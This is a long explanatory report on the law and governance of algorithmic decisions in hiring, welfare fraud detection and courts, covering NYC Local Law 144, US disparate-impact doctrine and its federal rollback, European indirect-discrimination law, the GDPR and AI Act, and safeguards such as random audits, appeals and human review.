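Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender, so a tool that screened out disabled or older applicants could pass.

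Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public report up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some of those companies may not use a tool that the law covers, so this figure is not a compliance rate.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say their tools do neither, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Many also lack data on applicants' race and gender. An employer that expects a bad result can therefore conclude that it does not need an audit, which is easier than manipulating one. If employers do this, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

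Enforcement has done little to prevent this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency relied on complaints, but applicants often do not know that an employer has used such a tool, according to a summary of the audit reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

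Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Applicants may be better or worse off as a result, and the law does not require those employers to test their human recruiters for bias.

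## What does the law forbid, and who can enforce it?

New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish disparities but doesn't limit their size. Whether a disparity is unlawful depends on other laws. In the United States, those laws protect rejected job applicants much better than people whom a benefit agency selects for a fraud check. Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules.

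### The test that began with Griggs

The American test goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for many of its jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

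The lower courts found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

In 1989 the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win by requiring workers to prove that an employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) sets out the steps that courts now follow:

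1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will do the job well.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs.

Suppose a warehouse rejects applicants with poor credit records, and this excludes 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. That disparity gets the case past the first step. If credit records don't predict theft or poor work, the warehouse loses at the second step. If they do, but reference checks predict them equally well with a smaller disparity, the warehouse can lose at the third for refusing to switch.

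### Jobs, federal money and the Constitution

Title VII covers both public and private employers, but only in their role as employers, so it does not protect someone who applies to a benefit office for benefits rather than a job.

The Constitution covers everything a government does, but it requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not violate the guarantee of equal protection. Three years later, the Court added that officials must have chosen a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. An agency can therefore learn that its model burdens one race more than another, keep using it, and still comply with the Constitution.

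Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most state and local benefit agencies, police forces and schools. Courts read the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination. But it also requires federal departments to write rules to carry it out, and for decades those rules went further. The Justice Department's rules barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect, and that wording fits scoring systems well.

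Private plaintiffs cannot enforce these rules. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court reasoned that people can sue under Title VI only over what the statute itself forbids, which is intentional discrimination. The department's rules forbade conduct that the statute allowed, so that right did not extend to them. After that, someone harmed by an unintended disparity could only complain to the federal department that funded the programme and hope it would act.

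| Law | Who must obey it | Can an unjustified impact break it? | Who can bring an impact case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers | Yes | Workers and federal enforcers |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing providers and lenders | Yes | People affected and federal enforcers |
| Title VI itself | Recipients of federal money | No | Nobody |
| Departments' rules under Title VI | Recipients of that department's money | Only if the department still has such a rule | That department |
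| Equal protection under the Constitution | Governments | No | Nobody |

The laws in the middle of this table largely do not cover federal agencies, because Title VI applies to recipients of federal money and not to the government's own operations. The racial gap in IRS audits is therefore hard to challenge in court without evidence that officials intended it.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give enforcement of that liability a low priority. In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

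The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. Three other departments followed in 2026:

- The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change with effect from 11 June.
- The Education Department announced its rule on 23 July. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) notes that the old standard had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often.
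- The Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule that also drops disparate impact, the subject of KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

These repeals ended a power that the government had seldom used. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 investigations and compliance reviews under Title VI for the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and did not record how many concerned only disparate impact. Over four years it had made about 21,600 financial awards. But a rarely enforced rule can still deter people. Michael Pillera, a civil rights lawyer quoted by ABC News, argued that school districts may be more likely to keep a harmful policy if they know nobody will investigate it.

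A Louisiana court case could make part of the retreat harder to undo. The state sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department in 2023 over their use of Title VI in pollution complaints. In August 2024 Judge James Cain (2024) barred both from enforcing their disparate-impact requirements against "any entity in the State of Louisiana". He considered the rules illegal everywhere, but Louisiana had asked only for an injunction covering the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana* (2024).

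A further ruling, in September 2026, concerned the EPA's disparate impact rules. According to the headline of Dickerson (2026), *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*, the judge cancelled the rules, but the article's summary describes a permanent ban on enforcing certain requirements against Louisiana entities. The difference matters to other states because cancelling a rule normally removes it nationwide. A later president could write new rules to replace those that departments have repealed, but would first have to overcome a court's finding that such rules are illegal.

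In May 2026 fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, over its changes to the disparate-impact rules for credit. The Title VI repeals may be open to a procedural objection because the Justice and Education departments both skipped the usual public comment period. The Justice Department says it could do so under an exception for rules about grants, benefits and contracts.

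### What remains, and who is right?

In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the EEOC's hiring guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Workers can still sue, though they can expect little help from the EEOC.

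Some states go further than federal law. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local governments from using criteria or methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour, national origin or gender. Its wording closely follows the old Title VI rules, but it lets people who are harmed sue, which *Sandoval* barred under the federal rules.

The government's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to discriminate on purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office concludes that an employer afraid of such cases will hire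 by race to keep its hiring figures even across racial groups.

Civil rights groups reply that a disparity alone has never been enough for liability. The National Women's Law Center says that an employer can keep any practice it can justify, unless there is a fairer one that works. Removing an unjustified barrier also helps people outside the group the barrier harms most. A pointless credit check, for instance, also excludes white applicants who once fell behind on a student loan.

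The government's worry has some basis, since some developers rebuild a model until it passes the four-fifths test. But the pressure is stronger when a practice is harder to justify. An employer that can cheaply prove its test works has little reason to adjust its results by race, while one that cannot afford a proper study may find it safer to do so. This is a reason to make good evidence easier to produce, which does not require abandoning the four-fifths test.

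The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination. It would make three changes:

- An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related.
- A worker would have to show from the start of the case that the practice itself caused the disparity.
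- A worker would have to prove that an alternative serves the employer's purposes equally well, including on cost.

The first change is the hardest to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer lost even though the courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make intent plausible, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on them.

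The opinion has better support in recent decisions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had written it to cover discriminatory results. The National Women's Law Center replies that a case about voting does not govern employment. The Court could extend its reasoning to Title VII. Until it does, courts have to apply the 1991 law, and an employer that relies on the opinion is taking a legal risk.

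### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was designed for. Many scholars think civil rights law struggles with algorithms, because nobody can see how algorithms reach decisions. Kim and Eisler give three reasons for disagreeing.

A model applies the same criteria every time, whereas a manager may judge the same application differently at different times. This makes a disparity in the model's results easier to attribute to a single cause.

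A model is also a specific practice that an expert can run again with one input changed, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. The same method can test possible alternatives at the third step. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a huge class action against Walmart, partly because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement and the workers could not identify a common way in which the managers had used it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court called the system a "unified policy" and let a nationwide claim go forward on a preliminary basis. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

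The third property, which Kim and Eisler call flatness, is that a model has no moods, motives or office culture to disentangle. An expert can compare its inputs with its outputs even if nobody understands its inner workings. Kim and Eisler add that a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot explain.

This last point is too optimistic. A company can show that a model's high scorers do better work without explaining how the model picked them, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading it would need to prove even less. The consistency argument is also weaker when people make the final decision. In Allegheny County, supervisors regularly overrode the child-welfare tool's defaults, so rerunning the tool would not reproduce the decisions made about families.

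Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see their own result but not the rates for each group. The proposed solutions include test applications from invented people, compulsory reporting of outcomes by group, and a right for regulators to see overall results. Their model for compulsory reporting is the EEOC's survey of employers, which the commission has since voted to end.

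This diagnosis is persuasive for employment and housing. It fits public benefits less well, because the main obstacle there is the law. A claimant with perfect evidence that a state fraud model has an unjustified disparate impact still cannot bring that claim under Title VI.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law applies a similar test but lets more people bring claims. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive covers social security, healthcare, education and housing as well as jobs. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none.

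The necessity test covers much of the separate third step in the American test, because a rule is hard to call necessary if a milder one would do. It can also include judging whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit, which is not directly part of the American test.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds more countries than EU law does, also prohibits indirect discrimination. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered school tests that sent a disproportionate number of Roma children to special schools. It found indirect discrimination without requiring proof of intent and accepted statistics as evidence.

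EU law also has gaps. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment, so a claim about benefits may depend on national law. The Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, although a rule about nationality can sometimes be a proxy for ethnicity.

In Great Britain the Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to public bodies and defines race to include nationality. The nationality gap in DWP's advances model could therefore support a claim of indirect discrimination, even though DWP does not count nationality as a protected trait. The department would have to justify the gap, probably by citing the equal refusal rates and the short delay.

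The Act also imposes a public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. An agency can breach this duty without harming anybody. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by testing live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities. Nobody had shown that the software was biased. The court did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse for failing to check.

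Unlike the American tests, this duty covers agencies that avoid finding a disparity by never looking for one. Its weakness is that it governs only how an agency decides. An agency that seriously studies a disparity and decides to accept it may satisfy the duty, though it can still lose a claim for indirect discrimination.

### Limits on automated decisions

The EU also regulates automated decisions that treat every group alike. Article 22 of its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, certain contracts, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

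An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office whose staff almost always follow the model.

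The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. The high-risk systems it covers include those that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use them must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

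The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed that date in 2026. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

The AI Act will also not cover some harmful systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written entirely by people. DUO's three-input rule for checking Dutch students would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although the law on indirect discrimination would still apply to it.

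### South Africa and Australia

South Africa's courts have examined automated benefit checks under a constitutional right to social assistance. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$20) a month to adults with almost no income. People had to apply online, and the benefits agency automatically checked their bank accounts and official databases. If more than R624 came into an account in a month, the system treated the person as having too much income to qualify.

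Money coming into an account is a poor proxy for income. A man with no earnings could lose the grant if his sister sent him R700 to pay for a funeral. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. It found that the online-only process, the broad definition of income, the automated checks and the limits on appeals unlawfully excluded people who qualified. The government sought leave to appeal.

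The claimants did not need to show that the system treated one group worse than another. People can use a right to assistance to challenge errors that affect everyone equally, which they cannot do under discrimination law.

The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear ways for people to seek a review and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. The government began consulting on one in late 2024. A separate change to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations that the Act covers, including federal agencies, will have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use for decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are.

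Robodebt's victims would have learned from this disclosure duty that a computer was involved, but the duty would not have stopped the government from averaging their incomes, because disclosing a method does not make it lawful or accurate.

### One fraud model under two legal systems

Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 Black and 10,000 white claimants, and its model chooses 1,800 of them for fraud checks. One input is how often a person has moved house, and Black claimants move more often because more of them rent. An outside expert compares the model with a version that leaves this input out:

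| | Current model | Without house moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants checked | 1,200 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| White claimants checked | 600 (6%) | 800 (8%) |
| Serious overpayments found | 480 | 470 |

If the agency is in an American state and is funded by the Department of Health and Human Services, the three-step test would once have worked as follows. The current model checks Black claimants at twice the rate of white claimants, and the comparison shows that house moves account for most of the gap. The agency can answer that finding overpayments is a legitimate purpose and that the model does it well. The dispute would then be over the alternative, which finds 2% fewer overpayments. Many people would say it works about as well, but it fails the Office of Legal Counsel's requirement that an alternative be equally effective.

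The claimants are unlikely to reach that stage today. They could never enforce the federal rule themselves, and the department has now dropped it. A constitutional claim would fail unless they proved that officials included house moves at least partly to burden Black claimants. They could sue under state law in Illinois, but many other states have no equivalent law.

In an EU country, the same claimants could sue under the national law that implements the Race Equality Directive. The disparity would probably be enough to make the agency justify its model. Preventing overpayments is a legitimate aim, and the model helps to achieve it, so the case would depend on necessity. It would be difficult for the agency to justify making 200 extra checks on Black claimants to find ten more overpayments. If the agency removed the input, it would still check 10% of Black claimants and 8% of white claimants,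 and it might have to justify that difference too.

Article 22 would apply only if the flag had a serious effect without real human involvement. If the system froze a person's payments as soon as it flagged them, the agency would need a law that allowed this and provided safeguards. If payments continued until an official had examined the case, Article 22 would probably not apply, and the claimants would have to rely on discrimination law.

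## Which safeguards outside the model help?

Agencies can close some gaps in legal protection without changing the model, using safeguards such as audits, appeals and random checks. These gaps arise because people who don't know they were scored can't legally challenge the score, and because courts can't weigh a disparity until someone has measured it.

### Assessments and registers

An agency should complete an impact assessment, a study of whom a system might harm, before using the system. Changing a bad target or dropping an unlawful method is easier at that stage. But an assessment helps only if someone is required to act on it. Robodebt went ahead despite early legal warnings, and the Dutch benefits office approved the privacy assessment of its risk model only after it had stopped using the model.

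DWP began using its advances model in 2021 and published a full fairness assessment in July 2025. The department found that the model referred some older groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP wrote that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for these groups. It promised to retrain the model but still described concerns about discrimination as minimal. An agency that assesses its own system knows it best but also has an incentive to judge it favourably.

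A public register lists agencies' systems in a standard format, so people can find out that a system exists. The UK published its standard in 2021, but few agencies used it until the government made entries compulsory for central departments. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 entries, all but nine published since the start of 2025. By the end of 2025, departments had published records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

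A register entry may still reveal little. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets agencies leave out information that could help people game a process. DWP withheld 17 fields of its entry for the advances model, including the model's name, though the name would be of little use to a fraudster. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can use freedom of information law to challenge a refusal to release information, but have no similar way to challenge omissions from the register.

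Australia has required federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) evaluated how well agencies complied. Many statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Agencies that ignore the duty face no penalty, as Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* points out.

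### Audits and the case against secrecy

An independent auditor can test what an agency says about its system, but only with real data. The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model could not measure its errors because the city withheld the results of its investigations. As a compromise, Amsterdam ran analyses on its own records for journalists.

A watchdog without data has to rely on the agency's word. The UK watchdog for EU citizens' rights, for example, closed its case on the advances model in August 2026 after seeking assurance from DWP, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Even a thorough audit does little for the public if the commissioning agency keeps it secret, as happened with the Latin American child-protection model.

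Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that secrecy lets officials escape public control. Officials act on the public's behalf, but they have their own interests and know far more about the system than outsiders do. A court service, for example, will face criticism if someone it released commits a crime, but few people notice a needless detention. It may prefer a score that leads it to detain too many people, and secrecy stops the public from finding out. Automation doesn't remove this motive, because the people who design or buy the system still have it.

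Cofone and Strandburg want agencies to disclose error rates by group, which would not help anyone game a score. A large disparity, or much more of one kind of error than the other, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency could try to rebut. The agency could show sensitive details to an oversight body instead of the public. But the proposal depends on figures that many agencies lack. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Such an agency would first have to collect the data.

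### Notice and appeal

A notice with reasons lets people correct the agency's factual errors, provided the notice states the facts the agency relied on. If a Robodebt letter had said "we assume you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight", someone who had worked for only half the year could have seen the mistake at once. A letter that mentioned only a "discrepancy" would not have shown her what was wrong.

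Agencies often fail to provide due process even without a model. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 officials handled nearly half of US food-aid denials improperly or without adequate notice.

An appeal protects people better if it suspends the penalty. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a benefit of $800 a month and an appeal takes five months. The claimant then has to live without $4,000 until the agency corrects its mistake. If payments continue during appeals, the agency may have to recover $4,000 from a claimant who loses, but it can usually afford to wait for the money more easily than a claimant can. Some people will appeal hopeless cases to keep getting paid, but faster hearings would limit that cost.

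American law gives only partial protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed the risk of a mistake and the interests of both sides, and let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing.

Appeals also correct errors only for the people who file them. If an agency wrongly penalises 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal and win, the other 900 remain penalised. The agency may cite the small number of overturned decisions as proof of its accuracy. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that due process should require agencies to measure the errors of automated systems and of the officials they assist. They point to the IRS's evaluations of its telephone help line as evidence that a large agency can do this.

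### Checking people at random

Random checks can supply much of the missing information. In the invented benefit agency, the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and 300 of those have serious errors. The agency doesn't know how many errors remain among the other 9,000 claims. If it checks 900 of those at random and finds 20 serious errors, it can estimate that the model missed about 200. That makes about 500 in total, or a base rate of 5%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 120 to 280 for missed errors and 4.2% to 5.8% for the base rate.

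The same sample weakens feedback loops. When the agency retrains its model, it can count each flagged claim once and each randomly checked claim ten times, because each randomly checked claim represents ten unflagged ones. The training data will then resemble the whole caseload instead of mainly the claims that the old model flagged.

An agency that wants an estimate independent of any model can sample from all its claims. The number it needs is:

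n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a 5% error rate within one percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = about 1,825

Once a caseload is large, its size hardly affects the number of checks needed. For DWP's 1.4 million advances a year, 1,825 checks would cover about one request in 770. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point would take four times as many checks, or about 7,300.

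Comparing groups also takes more checks. If a minority makes up 10% of the sample, that is only about 180 people, and the margin of error for that group will be about three points. The agency can sample small groups more heavily and adjust the totals, but only if it knows who belongs to them.

About 1,730 of the 1,825 people will have made no serious error. Asking for one document is a modest burden, but a home visit or a frozen payment is much harder to justify when the agency has no reason to suspect the person. The agency should keep paying people during the check and tell them it chose them at random.

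The evidence for random checks is strong. Elzayn and colleagues used them to separate the effect of the IRS's target from real differences between taxpayers, and journalists in Sweden used them as a fair comparison for the parental benefit model.

Random checks can fail if the organisation being checked controls the sample. *Don't look now* (2026) describes an American rule that requires water systems to check a random sample of the pipes they have recorded as lead-free. Water systems may draw the sample by a method that outsiders cannot reproduce, and may substitute another pipe if they can't get access to one. They could therefore avoid addresses where they expect to find lead. The proposed remedy is to order the list with a standard formula that combines each pipe's identifier with a published random number. Anyone can then work out which pipes come first and belong in the sample. A benefit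 agency could do the same with coded case numbers, as long as it fixed its list before the random number was published.

A check must also be able to find the problem. *Don't look now* gives the example of inspectors who examine only the outside of lead-lined pipes and so find no lead, however many pipes they examine. Similarly, if officials notice only 60% of serious errors, a true rate of 5% will look like 3%, and a larger sample won't correct this.

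### Can officials correct a score?

Agencies often say that a human makes the final decision. This works as a safeguard only if the official rejects the system's bad advice more often than its good advice.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment improved decisions about cash bail. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%, but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes overall or for white or non-white people.

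Following the tool's recommendations every time would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white people. The judge's discretion therefore prevented some of this harm, but the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

People in other jobs may be worse at spotting biased advice. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The European Commission adds that participants made less gender-biased choices with the fair AI, though their own biases still affected those choices. A fairer model helped more than having a person check a biased one.

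*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in courts and found that the scores had at most modest effects on decisions. Judges often overrode the scores and showed little sign of deferring to them blindly. But overrides don't reliably reduce disparities. In Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

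Another study in the review found that some of the 62 judges it covered outperformed the algorithm. The better judges seemed to make good use of extra information, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. Screeners in Allegheny County who caught wrong scores also had information that the tool lacked. Agencies should therefore give reviewers useful extra evidence and record how their overrides turn out for each group.

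### Several measures and a comparison

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several measures because they are harder to game all at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. England's star ratings drew on about 50 measures and still encouraged gaming, partly because a few key targets dominated a single rating. Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining measures into one score like this.

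A fraud team could report how many serious errors it found, how many it missed and how many honest claimants it delayed, with separate figures for each group. Thomas and Uminsky would add accounts from the people affected, who may mention harms nobody thought to count, such as a missed rent payment. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* points out that Goodhart's law also applies to the metrics auditors use, so auditors need the same caution.

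Even good measures can't show what would have happened without the system. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state began using a risk assessment tool widely. But Liu and colleagues warn that other reforms often accompany such tools, which makes it hard to isolate the tools' effect.

The same problem affects DWP's claim that its advances model helped to more than halve fraud. Schofield says that wider improvements in controls prevented far more fraud than the model did directly. That statement predates the effectiveness assessment in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). An agency could measure a system's effect more clearly by introducing it in randomly chosen offices first and comparing payments and hardship there with those in the other offices.

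### Language-model agents

Agencies are now adopting language models, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Ho and colleagues describe American states moving from fraud detection to chatbots and then to tools that help decide claims. One state claimed that its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month.

Buyers often compare such systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that a useful benchmark should test realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, and report cost and fairness. They examined more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that did all of this. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness, and only one reported both fairness and cost.

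Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers. In a sample that experts also labelled, the model marked fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the experts did, so it may have missed some. But since only one benchmark reported both cost and fairness, this is unlikely to change the overall finding much. An agent's high score for writing software is weak evidence of whether it will wrongly reject claimants who write poor English, so an agency has to test that on its own cases.

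*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a more limited use, in which a language model reads American food-aid cases before payment and flags specific problems for staff to check. This could save time, because staff who have only a risk score know that a case may contain an error but still have to find it. But neither the model nor a random check that only rereads the same documents can catch income from an undisclosed job if the documents contain no trace of it.

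### Not scoring at all

An agency can also choose not to use a score. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what the organisation would do without the model, such as applying manual rules and priority categories. These alternatives can also be biased, as the decisions of Amsterdam's caseworkers were, so they need the same tests.

In its fairness assessment, DWP rejected two alternatives to its advances model: doing nothing, and demanding full evidence from everyone before payment. It did not discuss options in between, such as relying on random checks and its other fraud controls. DWP has also not disclosed the model's cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the direct savings cover it.

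Agencies have the strongest case for not scoring people when the label is unreliable, the model barely beats random selection, or a false flag does serious harm. In those cases, changing the rules may work better than predicting who will break them. Australia could have asked for fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt, and France could ask its poorest families to declare their income less often. When scores decide who gets scarce help, Liu and colleagues note that an agency may achieve more by increasing the supply, for instance by paying for another caseworker instead of a better ranking.
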